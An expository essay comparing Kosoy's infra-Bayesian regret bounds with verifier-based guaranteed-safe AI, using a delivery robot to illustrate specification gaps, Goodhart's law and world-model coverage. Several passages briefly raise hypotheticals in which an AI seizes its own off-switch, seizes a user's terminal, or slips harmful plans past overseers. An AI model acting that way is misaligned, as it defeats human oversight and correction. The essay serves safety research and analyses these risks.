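S is the smallest sine, over all actions and all laws in the class, of the angle at which a law's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose that outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1 and that a law restricts the average outcome to a straight line. The sine is 1 for a line through the centre, about 0.14 for a line at a distance of 0.99 from the centre, and 0 for a tangent. When the line is nearly tangent, a point in the disc may be very close to the line but far from the part of the line inside the disc. With an exact tangent, a point only 0.005 from the line can be 0.1 from the one outcome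 that the law allows. Small errors in the average can then hide large differences in reward.

Appel and Kosoy call R a generalized condition number. It tends to be large when some differences between laws affect the outcomes much more strongly than others, so the learner can easily miss the weaker ones. R also depends on how one scales the equations, and one may choose the scaling that makes it smallest.

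S and R are both small in many natural cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses doses every month for a patient with three symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and one unknown number. The probability of symptom C depends on the doses, which other symptoms are present, and four more unknown numbers. Nobody can predict symptom B. In this example, S is 1 and R is at most 12.

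Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which hold for every possible learner. They show how much of the upper bound is unavoidable.

| Quantity | How it enters Kosoy's upper bound | What any bound proportional to √T must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Z, dimension of the parameter space | Z² | At least Z |
| S, the sine | 1/S | More than any power of 1/S below one half |
| R, the condition number | R | At least R^(1/3) |
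| W, number of equations | W^(5/6) | Unknown |

The growth with √T itself is also unavoidable, apart from logarithms, because ordinary linear bandits already require it.

The robot's laws are not in this class. Its outcome is either an accident or no accident, so the expected outcome is a single number. A linear equation can only fix that number or leave it unconstrained, so restricting it to a range from 0.001 to 0.002 requires inequalities. The adversarial algorithms still work with two routes, but inequalities can be very hard to learn when there are many actions.

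For example, suppose that each action is a direction in space and one direction is the hidden target. The law requires only that the reward be at least the cosine of the angle between the action and the target, so choosing the target guarantees a reward of 1. The adversary can give a reward of 0.99 for every direction whose cosine is below 0.99. A failed attempt therefore rules out only a small patch of directions around the one tried. In eleven-dimensional space, covering all the directions with such patches takes more than two billion attempts. If the law instead required the reward to equal the cosine, a single attempt would rule out almost all directions.

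The lower bound for S makes this precise with a family of laws that become more like inequalities as S approaches zero. If S shrinks in proportion to 1/T, regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the actions. This rate is T^(1/3) for D = 4 and T^0.9 for D = 21, which is close to losing a constant amount every round. For the robot, a description in terms of ranges, which suits a verifier well, can be a poor starting point for a learner with many routes to choose from.

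In favourable cases, regret can also grow much more slowly than √T. Suppose that whenever a bad action is optimal under an overly favourable law, the average outcomes that law allows for the action differ by at least g from those the true law allows. A limited amount of data then refutes each such law, and Kosoy proves that regret grows only as the logarithm of T, divided by g. When T is a million, its logarithm is about 14 and its square root is 1,000. But the bound's other factors can be enormous. For a repeated game against an opponent with unknown payoffs, one factor is the number of entries in the payoff table raised to the power 17/3, which exceeds 200 billion when each player has ten moves.

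### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy removed the restriction to linear laws. They extended a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues that reduces learning to two separate tasks, predicting what will happen and choosing actions based on the predictions.

The prediction part works like a betting market. The algorithm sets odds on the outcomes of each action, and each law in the class has a bettor who bets against the market whenever the odds conflict with that law. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a law is true and the odds keep conflicting with it, its bettor makes a steady profit. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so the errors must eventually stop. For a finite class of |H| laws, the total error (in a suitable unit) is at most ln(2|H|/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Making the class a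 thousand times larger adds only about 7 to this limit.

Another bettor is necessary because laws are incomplete. Suppose a law puts the accident probability on route B anywhere between 0 and 0.01, the market's forecast is 0, and the true probability is 0.01. The forecast is consistent with the law, so that law's bettor has no reason to bet against it, but it makes the route look better than it is. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. In ordinary learning theory, accurate predictions rule out such overestimates without an extra bettor.

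The second task is to choose actions, and its difficulty depends on the *decision-estimation coefficient*. This measures how much reward a learner may lose under laws that its observations can hardly distinguish from its current forecast. For each probability distribution over actions, there is a largest gap between V_h and the reward that the forecast predicts, among laws close to the forecast. The coefficient is the smallest such gap that any distribution can achieve for the worst-case forecast. A good choice of actions either keeps this gap small or produces data that distinguish the laws.

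"Close" here refers to the squared *Hellinger distance*, which measures how easy it is to distinguish two distributions by sampling. For accident probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01, it is about 0.0015, so it takes several hundred trips to tell them apart. The distance from a forecast to a law is the distance to the nearest distribution that the law allows, and is zero if the law allows the forecast. Appel and Kosoy also make the cutoff gradual, so a law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight.

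Their main theorem states that regret is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient when the permitted squared distance is ε², and ε² equals the market's total error limit divided by T. The term α is an upper bound on the total amount by which the market overestimates rewards. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term grows as √T, and for the betting market α does too.

The robot example shows how large the bound's constants are. For a million trips and a finite class of laws, the second and third terms add up to more than 6,000, even with the best choice of δ. A robot that never learns and always takes route B has a regret of at most 8,000. The theorem guarantees that learning eventually helps, but after a million trips its bound is hardly better than the one for that robot.

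The theory also determines which classes are *learnable*, meaning that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^c for some c < 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the prediction errors grow slowly enough. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The upper and lower bounds on regret can still differ. For a coefficient that shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

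Applying the theory to the linear laws of Kosoy's thesis replaces Z² with Z in the regret bound. For a class with 100 parameters, this makes the bound about 100 times smaller. The bound's dependence on the dimension now matches that of ordinary linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient algorithm.

### When actions have lasting effects

In the game so far, the permitted outcomes depend only on the current action. For a robot with a battery, they also depend on earlier actions, because a long trip now limits what the robot can do next. One can model this with a set of states and a law that assigns to each state and action a credal set over the next state and the reward.

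The easier case is learning in *episodes*, where the robot returns to the same starting state after a fixed number of steps. Appel and Kosoy treat a policy for the whole episode as one action, and everything that happens in the episode as one outcome. For s states, a possible actions, m steps per episode and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of order m√(s³aT), with each episode's reward scaled so that the benchmark is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

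With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the new bound is about 1,265√T. Regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, so even without constants and logarithms the bound rules out nothing in the first 1.6 million episodes. The low benchmark is essential, because regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length in some problems of this kind.

Without episodes, an early mistake could affect everything that follows. *Finite-state communicating laws* exclude such traps by assumption. A law is *communicating* if, for any two of its states, the learner has a policy that gets from one to the other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does within the law. *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* illustrates a model with states using tiger conservation, where the population is either present in an area or locally extinct. Such a model is communicating only if the conservationists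 can reliably bring the tigers back, for instance by releasing animals from elsewhere.

Kosoy proved that any class of finite-state communicating laws is learnable, according to the blog post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. This holds even if the learner cannot observe the state directly. "Learnable" has a weaker meaning here than in Appel and Kosoy's theory: for every law in the class, the average regret per step must approach zero as the learner gives more weight to the distant future. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

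For laws without states, the post gives a short proof that also works for the robot. The robot takes the route with the lower accident rate so far and occasionally tries the other one, less and less often but never stopping. In the long run, the average on route A cannot exceed 0.002, whatever the adversary does. The robot therefore prefers route B only while the average there is no higher than on route A. The adversary can make the robot switch back and forth, but can't push its overall accident rate above 0.002 in the limit.

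The post also explains that these learners are Bayesian in the sense that one can give each law a prior weight and look for the policy with the lowest weighted average regret. If the class is learnable and contains at most countably many laws, and the prior gives each law nonzero weight, this policy learns the class. Finding it is usually intractable, so most of the theory concerns algorithms whose regret is low but not necessarily the lowest.

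The *password game* shows how slow learning can be even when every mistake is reversible. A terminal has a secret password of n + 1 binary digits, and the learner enters one digit per step. After a wrong password, the terminal clears the entry and the learner starts again. The correct password opens a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the learner stays there. The learner can get from any state to any other within a small multiple of n steps, so the game is communicating. It is also simple to describe, requiring only a short set of rules and the n + 1 digits of the password.

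But the learner gets no hint about the right password from a wrong attempt. There are 2^(n+1) possibilities, so the learner needs about 2^n attempts on average, each of n + 1 steps. For a 40-digit password, that is about 22 trillion steps, or 700 years at a thousand steps per second. The learner earns nothing until then, while an agent that knew the password would start earning after 40 steps.

Therefore, no regret bound can be polynomial in the length of the description and the time it takes to get from one state to another. Bounds that grow with the number of states, such as the one for episodes, are consistent with this only because the game has 2^(n+1) states, one for each partial entry and one for the open terminal. An ordinary environment is a special case of a law, so infra-Bayesian learners face the same delay.

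## What each bound promises, and what follows when the goal is wrong

A verifier checks a policy against a fixed standard, whereas a regret bound compares a learner with V*, the best worst-case value available under the true law. That comparison gets easier when every option is bad. Suppose roadworks raise the accident probability to as much as 0.3 on route A and 0.4 on route B. A verifier that requires 99.5 per cent of trips to be safe now rejects every policy, and the robot stays in the depot. V* drops to 0.7, so a learner that has an accident on three trips in ten has zero regret.

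A designer can build the standard into the reward by adding "stay in the depot" as a third action. The robot never leaves if staying earns 1, and always leaves if staying earns 0. If staying earns 0.995, the best policy sends the robot out only when some route has a worst-case value above 0.995, which is the verifier's rule. But a learner that doesn't know the accident probabilities still has to make trips to find out whether the routes meet the standard.

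### From regret to accidents

Let the reward be 1 for a trip without a violation and 0 for a trip with one. If N is the number of violations in T trips, the total reward is T − N. Regret is then R_T = T·V* − (T − E[N]), which rearranges to

E[N] = T(1 − V*) + R_T.

The first term is the number of violations expected from the best policy in the worst case, and the second is the number of extra violations expected because the agent has to learn. In the earlier example of a √T bound over 1,000,000 trips, the limit of 3,000 expected accidents is 2,000 from the first term plus 1,000 from the second.

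The equation follows from how its terms are defined, so it holds in any environment. The figure of 3,000 also requires the regret theorem to apply, so one of the learner's laws must be true. A trip with five collisions counts as one violation. The robot must also be able to continue after each accident, so the figure does not cover violations that end the process.

The equation also requires the reward to measure only violations. If the reward covers punctuality too, the equation becomes an inequality. Suppose a trip earns at most 1, and at most 1 − c if there is a violation. The same steps then give E[N] ≤ (T(1 − V*) + R_T)/c. If an accident lowers the reward by only 0.1 and nothing else lowers it, V* is 0.9998, and a regret of 1,000 allows (200 + 1,000)/0.1 = 12,000 accidents. A given amount of regret therefore provides a weaker safety guarantee when an accident lowers the reward by less.

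None of this limits the chance of having any accident at all. Markov's inequality, the standard way to get from an average to a probability, bounds the probability of k or more accidents by E[N]/k. This bound is 10 per cent for k = 30,000, but for k = 1 it is 3,000, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The bound for k = 1 is useful only if the expected number of accidents is below 1. A regret bound of √T can never guarantee that, even if one route is perfectly safe and V* is 1, because √T already equals 1 after a single trip.

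Markov's inequality already gives the lowest limit on the chance of an accident that can be derived from expected regret alone. Suppose one of two routes always causes an accident, the other never does, and the robot doesn't know which is which. It chooses at random on the first trip and takes the safe route from then on. Its expected regret is 0.5 however many trips it makes, and no learner can guarantee less. Its chance of an accident is 50 per cent, exactly the limit that Markov's inequality gives.

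### From a verified policy to regret

The conversion in the other direction needs no learning. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy's expected reward is at least v on every trip, whatever has happened before. Its expected total is then at least T·v, so

R_T ≤ T(V* − v).

This holds if the real environment stays within the verifier's model. For "always take A", v is 0.998. If the loose law is the only true one, V* is also 0.998, so the policy's regret is at most zero.

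V* can be higher than v if the designers did not know about a better option. Under the tight law, which makes route B safer, V* is 0.9995, so always taking route A may lose 0.0015 per trip. The total loss grows in proportion to T, so a learner with a bound of √T eventually has the better guarantee, but only after 1/(V* − v)² trips. Here that is about 444,000 trips, or 24 years at fifty trips a day.

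| | "Always take A", verified | Learner with regret of at most √T |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents in 1,000,000 trips, loose law | At most 2,000 | At most 3,000 |
| Expected accidents in 1,000,000 trips, tight law | At most 2,000 | At most 1,500 |
| Chance that the first 100 trips are free of accidents | At least 81.9 per cent | No guarantee |

The conversion loses information if the verifier has scored only the run as a whole. An 81.9 per cent chance of 100 accident-free trips implies an expected reward of at least 81.9, so regret is at most 99.8 − 81.9 = 17.9. The per-trip figure gives a regret bound of zero for the same policy. The whole-run bound is looser because the score does not rule out that all 100 trips end in accidents in the remaining 18.1 per cent of cases.

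### When the goal leaves something out

Both kinds of theorem take the goal as given. Suppose the robot can also use a route C, along a ramp that wheelchair users need. The probability of an accident on each trip is at most 0.0001, but the robot blocks the ramp on one trip in five, and neither the specification nor the reward includes ramps. A verifier approves "always take C" based on a correct proof that the chance of 100 accident-free trips is at least 99 per cent.

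The regret bound goes further and requires the robot to use the ramp. V* is now 0.9999, so if every route is at its worst, each trip on route A adds 0.0019 to the regret and each trip on route B adds more. A learner whose regret is at most 1,000 over a million trips can therefore make at most about 526,000 trips on those two routes. It makes at least 474,000 trips on route C and blocks the ramp about 95,000 times, and a tighter regret bound would make it block the ramp more often.

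In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains that the choice of objective is what turns a performance guarantee into a safety guarantee. In his deliberately unrealistic example, the objective is "don't kill anyone", so a system that is sure to score well cannot kill many people. Byrnes also reconstructs a more ambitious argument that a regret bound indirectly rules out an AI seizing control of its own off-switch, because an AI that did so would score badly. This works only if the objective penalises seizing the switch. Byrnes adds that for systems that actively plan how to improve their own picture of the world, researchers might have to exclude such failures before they could prove a regret bound.

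Other learners can have this problem too. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a misspecified reward as one reason a model may do well on its training objective and still act unsafely.

A small omission can do so much damage because of *Goodhart's law*, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Accident-free trips are a fair measure of good behaviour while the robot chooses among ordinary routes, because most ordinary routes with few accidents do little other harm. But an optimiser searches for the highest score, and some policies score highly because of what the measure leaves out.

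Suppose one policy in 10,000 exploits such a gap and scores higher than all the others. A designer who tries ten policies at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, but an optimiser that compares all 10,000 will choose it. The measure can therefore look excellent in tests and fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning.

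One could try to define harm in general instead of listing accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation has a default utility, which is the utility one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a wheelchair user's default utility is 0.9, the blocked ramp lowers their actual utility to 0.6, and it would have stayed at 0.9 if the robot had taken route A. By this definition, the robot has caused harm.

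If the default were 0.5, however, the same delay would not count. The difficulty now lies in choosing the utilities and defaults for everyone the robot might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the definition an appealing starting point but admit that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Bounded, conservative and narrow specifications

Guaranteed-safe AI has several ways to limit the damage from an imperfect specification. One is the upper limit on scores in Definition B.1, but this limit alone does not stop the optimisation. For example, the chance of 100 accident-free trips cannot exceed 100 per cent, but a robot that maximises it still chooses route C, at 99 per cent, over route A, at 81.9 per cent.

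The pressure ends only if the designer settles for a level that the system can reach, such as the operator's 80 per cent. Route A is then good enough, so nothing pushes the robot towards the ramp, though nothing keeps it away either. If the operator then picks the fastest of the approved policies, selecting for speed may again lead to a policy that exploits the gap.

Meeting a *conservative* specification is meant to be sufficient for safety, but not necessary. For example, the robot might have to stay two metres away from every ramp, door and crossing, which rules out many harmless trips. But if every policy that meets the specification really is safe, no amount of optimisation among those policies can do harm. This makes a conservative specification the strongest of these answers to Goodhart's law.

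The weakness of this guarantee is that no verifier can prove that a list of hazards is complete. A rule about ramps, doors and crossings, for example, does not limit noise at night. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention rules that need no such list, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. But these rules can also exclude useful behaviour, since a delivery robot has to influence the world to deliver anything.

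Narrow tasks avoid much of the problem because there is less to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a login system cannot admit anyone without the right credentials, that AI hardware works only in certain places or for a limited time, and that a DNA synthesizer cannot make *certain* pathogens. For the synthesizer, the specification can be a list of sequences, so the proof covers exactly what its authors intended.

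However, someone who wants to cause harm can look for a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious screening system, which rejects any sequence that *could* be used to make something harmful. That would catch dangerous sequences missing from the list, but it requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and the specification is no longer simple. Narrow specifications are therefore a good way to secure particular machines, but they don't extend easily to an AI that can do many kinds of work.

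Another advantage of a written specification is that outsiders can read it. Before the robot makes its first trip, a disability group could notice that the specification omits ramps. Dalrymple and colleagues count this kind of scrutiny among the main benefits of their approach. They also suggest that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A specification that counts only accidents and one that also counts obstructions would differ on route C, but a person or an AI system has to think of obstructions first.

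Instead of writing a specification, developers can learn it from data about what people do or prefer. Dalrymple and colleagues are cautious about this because most kinds of data fit several different reward functions, even in unlimited amounts. The result can also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. People usually cannot interpret the learned function, so the disability group would not have a specification it could read.

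### Goals that concern things the agent cannot see

The learning-theoretic programme faces an earlier problem, which is that reward in reinforcement learning normally depends on what the agent observes, but people care about many things they never observe. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy gives the example of the number of people who suffer from malaria. She calls the problem *value ontology*, since a goal must be stated in terms other than the agent's own observations. If the robot's only camera faces forwards, a reward calculated from the image cannot directly penalise the robot for blocking a ramp behind it.

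One remedy is to reward the agent for the hidden quantity's average value, given what it has observed. Kosoy objects, among other things, that a guarantee about this average does not carry over to the quantity itself. For example, suppose the robot is equally likely to be in one of two cities. In the first, nobody uses the ramp, and a trip on route C is worth 1. In the second, somebody always needs the ramp, and the trip is worth 0. Route A is worth 0.4 in both. The robot observes the same things in both cities, so it can never tell which one it is in. Route C is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot always takes it and has no regret by that measure. If it is in the second city, it loses 0.4 on every trip compared with taking route A.

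Kosoy's proposal, *hidden rewards*, attaches the reward to states of the world that the agent may not see. Regret can then be defined by what actually matters, but the agent may still lack the evidence to learn. The robot sees the same things in both cities, so it behaves the same way in both. If it takes route C on a fraction p of its trips, its average regret per trip is 0.6(1 − p) in the first city and 0.4p in the second. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.6, where both are 0.24. Every learner therefore loses at least 0.24 per trip on average in one of the cities, however long it runs. Kosoy notes that excluding traps is not enough to make hidden rewards learnable.

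Infra-Bayesian laws can partly solve this problem. If a single law leaves open which city the robot is in, the worst-case value of route C is 0, and the benchmark is the 0.4 that route A guarantees. A robot that always takes route A then has no regret. In the first city it earns 0.4 per trip when it could have earned 1, but it never blocks anyone who needs the ramp.

A guaranteed-safe specification can refer to hidden states directly, because it scores a policy against the world model rather than the robot's observations. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to depend on how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. The world model must then include the ramp and its users, so somebody has to know about them in advance.

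### Physicalist Superimitation

We can be able to state a goal about hidden things and still not know what the goal should be. A writer on formal verification remarks in *an anthropic principle for formulations of ai alignment* that we are far from knowing how to formalise our values precisely enough, whether designers write them into an AI or the AI learns them. Kosoy's proposal, *Physicalist Superimitation*, has the AI infer what a particular person, the *user*, is trying to achieve and then pursue the same goals far more effectively. Kosoy has since renamed it Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

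The proposal is "physicalist" because its hypotheses describe the universe as a whole, including which computations take place in it, whereas an ordinary learner's hypotheses only describe its own inputs and outputs. In its simplest version, the procedure for each hypothesis is:

1. Find all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
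3. Infer the user's utility function, a numerical score for how good each possible course of events is.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all hypotheses, using for each hypothesis the utility function inferred for its user. This specifies what the AI should maximise, but Kosoy does not yet know a practical algorithm for doing so.

The first step needs a test for whether a computation is an agent. Kosoy's tentative measure takes a candidate goal and prior beliefs, and finds the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does. It then subtracts the length of the description of the goal and prior. The system's score is the highest result across all goals and priors.

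Suppose the shortest program that plays chess as well as a certain player has a million bits, and a description of the goal and the prior takes a thousand. The score is then at least 999,000. The goal of making exactly the moves the player makes would give a score of about zero, because its description has to contain the whole player. The measure therefore excludes contrived goals that would make anything look like an agent.

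The definition does not limit how long the programs may run, so a very short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. With such programs allowed, even a strong player would get a low score. Kosoy expects the final version to need a measure of program length that accounts for computing time.

Kosoy uses cause and effect to identify the user. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs and whom it can watch through a camera. Early on, the two influence each other more directly than the AI and any other agent do. The AI is meant to infer its goal only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change them into someone easier to satisfy. Kosoy acknowledges that there must be no other agent in the room, and mostly leaves aside how to extend the method to groups.

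*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* criticises attempts of this kind, including COSI. If the designers define the user as whoever controls a certain terminal, the machine may seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's version has some protection against this, because seizing a terminal later does not change who was in the room at the start. The essay's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that any precise definition of "agent" or "user" may contain an unnoticed philosophical mistake, and few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them.

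The third step, inferring the utility function, is also unproved. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true. An agent could dislike an option it never takes more or less strongly without behaving any differently. For example, someone who never gambles behaves the same whether they find casinos dull or appalling. The difference could matter a great deal once a powerful AI starts changing the world.

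Kosoy points out that an AI can infer a user's goals perfectly only if the user already pursues them perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. Real people don't pursue their goals perfectly, so errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage, such as faster hardware, but there is no proof that the advantage outweighs the errors.

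Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function *according to the user's beliefs*. The AI may still have more evidence than the user, so it can do better than the user would. The beliefs matter because an AI with the right goal and a bizarre view of the world could still be disastrous. To show that the AI's beliefs would be acceptable, Kosoy relies on another informal conjecture, that two physicalist agents in the same universe reach similar conclusions if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. Even if the conjecture is true, it is unclear whether a human counts as a physicalist agent.

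The original framework also placed an odd restriction on values, so the AI might have ignored a user's wish that certain computations not take place. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a seemingly satisfactory solution. Physicalist Superimitation is currently one candidate approach, as Kosoy describes it in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application for the research group.

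Some critics deny that a utility function can represent what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of human values and that some values may be incommensurable. Suppose someone cannot say which of two careers is better, and still cannot say after one of them offers an extra $1,000 a year. If the careers had equal utility, the extra money should have made that one better. The paper proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles instead of with anyone's preferences.

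Kosoy replies that asking which AI to build already assumes that people have values and choose according to them, so a model that makes the same assumption is appropriate here even if it is only approximate. The sun's centre of mass is not perfectly well defined either, because it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use the concept without difficulty.

The reply justifies using an approximate model, but the comparison with the sun ignores the effect of optimisation. An error of a few metres in the sun's centre of mass does no harm, because nobody is searching for the situation in which it matters most. An AI that maximises an inferred utility function does conduct such a search, and the proposal places no limit on the size of the AI's impact, which Kosoy counts as an advantage. Goodhart's law therefore applies to an inferred goal as much as to a written one.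 Physicalist Superimitation would be safe only if its errors were small in the situations that a powerful optimiser would seek out, and Kosoy has not yet proved any bound on those errors.

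## What must be true of the world for each bound to hold

A bound can fail even when the specification is perfect, because the world may behave in a way the mathematics doesn't cover. Each programme therefore needs a *coverage assumption*. A verifier's bound holds only if the world model allows what actually happens, and a regret bound holds only if at least one law in the learner's class allows it.

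Dalrymple and colleagues include the first of these in their informal definition of guaranteed-safe AI. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen.

For the delivery robot, the verifier's assumption is that the real accident probability on the chosen route always lies within the model's range for that route. A proof about "always take A" therefore doesn't depend on the range for route B, but a learner that tries both routes needs a law that is right about both.

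The same law must also hold throughout. Suppose one law puts the accident probability on route A between 0.001 and 0.002, another puts it between 0.008 and 0.01, and the real probability moves from the first range to the second every winter. No single law fits every trip, so the regret bound doesn't apply. It would apply if we added a law with a range of 0.001 to 0.01.

### Sets of distributions in verified designs

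Neither assumption requires exact predictions, since world models and laws can both use credal sets. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for modelling people, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and people would struggle to understand it. They suggest that the model instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the policy against every one. For example, the model can allow that a pedestrian may or may not step off the kerb without assigning probabilities. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, and the paper cites Kosoy for it.

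An earlier plan, Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, was more closely connected to Kosoy's theory. It proposed that people and AI systems build an infra-Bayesian model of the world, and that a verifier prove bounds on a policy's performance in that model. The plan assumed that the model could describe enough of the world for the plan to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that people could still understand the model as well as they understand existing science.

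According to a footnote, "infra-Bayesian" here mostly means credal sets. Davidad rejected the more ambitious theory behind Physicalist Superimitation for this purpose because he expected policies based on it to violate conservative safety requirements. The draft was described as largely outdated in a March 2024 note, but the interest in credal sets continued. The teams that his British programme engaged to define languages for world models include specialists in imprecise probability.

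Even when both programmes use credal sets, they differ in whether the set is given or discovered. Kosoy and Pathak make the same distinction between their work and research on *smoothed adversaries*, opponents that may choose any distribution that doesn't concentrate too much probability in one place. Those distributions also form a credal set, but the learner knows it in advance.

In one of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms, the learner starts with a small guess at the set of possible average outcomes. It repeats one action for a block of rounds, and if the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. The learner may never find the whole set, but this does no harm because it misses only outcomes that the adversary never uses.

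A world model doesn't correct itself in this way unless somebody builds a procedure around it, such as the monitors and renewed approvals described earlier. The learner does correct itself, but the proof that its corrections work applies only if the true law consists of linear equations of the kind that the class contains.

### When route A is worse than its range

Suppose the real accident probability on route A is 0.01, but the world model's upper limit is 0.002. The verifier certifies that the chance of at least one accident in 100 trips is at most 18.1 per cent. The real chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4 per cent. The operator asked for at least an 80 per cent chance of 100 accident-free trips but gets about 36.6 per cent.

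The proof is correct, and simple arithmetic is enough to confirm that the certificate is valid. The (1 − ε)^n factor for model error would have helped only if someone had already allowed for an error this large by setting ε to at least 0.008.

How well a learner does depends on which laws are in its class. Suppose the class contains the loose law, which has the usual ranges, and a *reversed law*, which swaps the ranges of the two routes. Suppose also that the reversed law is true and the accident probability on route A stays at 0.01. Both laws have a best worst-case value of 0.998, so the learner may well start with route A. After 1,000 trips, there is an 87 per cent chance that it has had at least seven accidents, compared with less than 0.5 per cent under the loose law. The learner can then discard the loose law and switch to route B, having had about eight more accidents than the benchmark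 allows.

A verified robot that always takes route A receives the same evidence but has no rule for acting on it. Unless a monitor or a person intervenes, it will have about 10,000 accidents in a million trips on average, compared with the 2,000 its certificate permits.

Without the reversed law, the learner would lose most of this advantage. The data would refute its only law, and the regret theorem doesn't cover what happens next. The learner could at least report that its class is wrong, as a good monitor also would.

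Smaller errors are harder to notice but less harmful. If the real probability on route A is 0.0025, the chance of an accident in 100 trips is 22.1 per cent, not far above the certified figure. Detecting the error as reliably as in the previous example takes more than 100,000 trips, or over five years at fifty trips a day. With enough data, the learner will reject even a law that is almost true. The regret proofs assume that the learner never discards the true law, so they do not cover this case, and the learner might abandon a route that was nearly as good as expected.

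### How wide to make the set

Widening the set is an obvious precaution. The table shows what happens as the designers raise the highest accident probability they allow on route A, assuming that route B may be at least as dangerous.

| Highest accident probability allowed on route A | Upper bound on the chance of an accident in 100 trips | Learner's benchmark for 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18.1 per cent | 998 |
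| 0.005 | 39.4 per cent | 995 |
| 0.01 | 63.4 per cent | 990 |
| 0.05 | 99.4 per cent | 950 |
| 1 | 100 per cent | 0 |

In the last row, the accident probability can't fall outside its range, but both bounds are vacuous, since a robot that had an accident on every trip would satisfy them. The operator's requirement of 80 per cent leaves little room for caution, because it is not met once the limit exceeds about 0.0022. If the designers raise the original limit of 0.002 by 12 per cent as a safety margin, the verifier rejects route A.

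A learner's class can include both a narrow law and a wide one. Its benchmark is then 998 if the narrow law is true and 990 if only the wide one is. A verifier can also produce two results, 18.1 per cent if the limit is 0.002 and 63.4 per cent if it is 0.01, but the learner can change its route when it finds out which limit applies. Including both laws makes the class larger, and a larger class usually takes more data to learn.

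This also means that the learner's coverage assumption is trivial if it sets no minimum on the true law's worst-case value, because one can always add a law that permits everything, and that law is always true. The important assumption is that some true law has a high enough worst-case value to be useful.

A comment on davidad's plan describes the same balance for a powerful AI. For every harmful plan the AI might try to slip past its overseers, the set must contain a model in which the harm is visible, so that the plan fails in the worst case. But the set must not contain so many far-fetched possibilities that every useful policy fails too. For example, a model without probabilities for how molecules move would have to allow for all the air in a room gathering in one corner. Excluding such cases requires probabilities, and each probability is another claim about the world that may be wrong.

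Widening also works only for quantities already in the model. Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, that the infra-Bayesian approach helps with known risks that are hard to assign odds to, such as a sudden financial crisis. It does not help with risks nobody has thought of. The robot's model records only whether a trip ends in an accident, so no range of accident probabilities covers the theft of the robot.

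### Can anyone show that a world model covers reality?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time directly examining the threats people worry about and whether each would really be a problem.

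Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection, quoted by Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that guarantees will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers could guarantee that the lander's onboard software had no internal bugs, but had no proof about the landing itself. Dickson adds that a model would need detailed and complete data about its starting state.

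Ammann replies that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. If the model also allows for a range of starting states, nobody has to measure the actual starting state completely.

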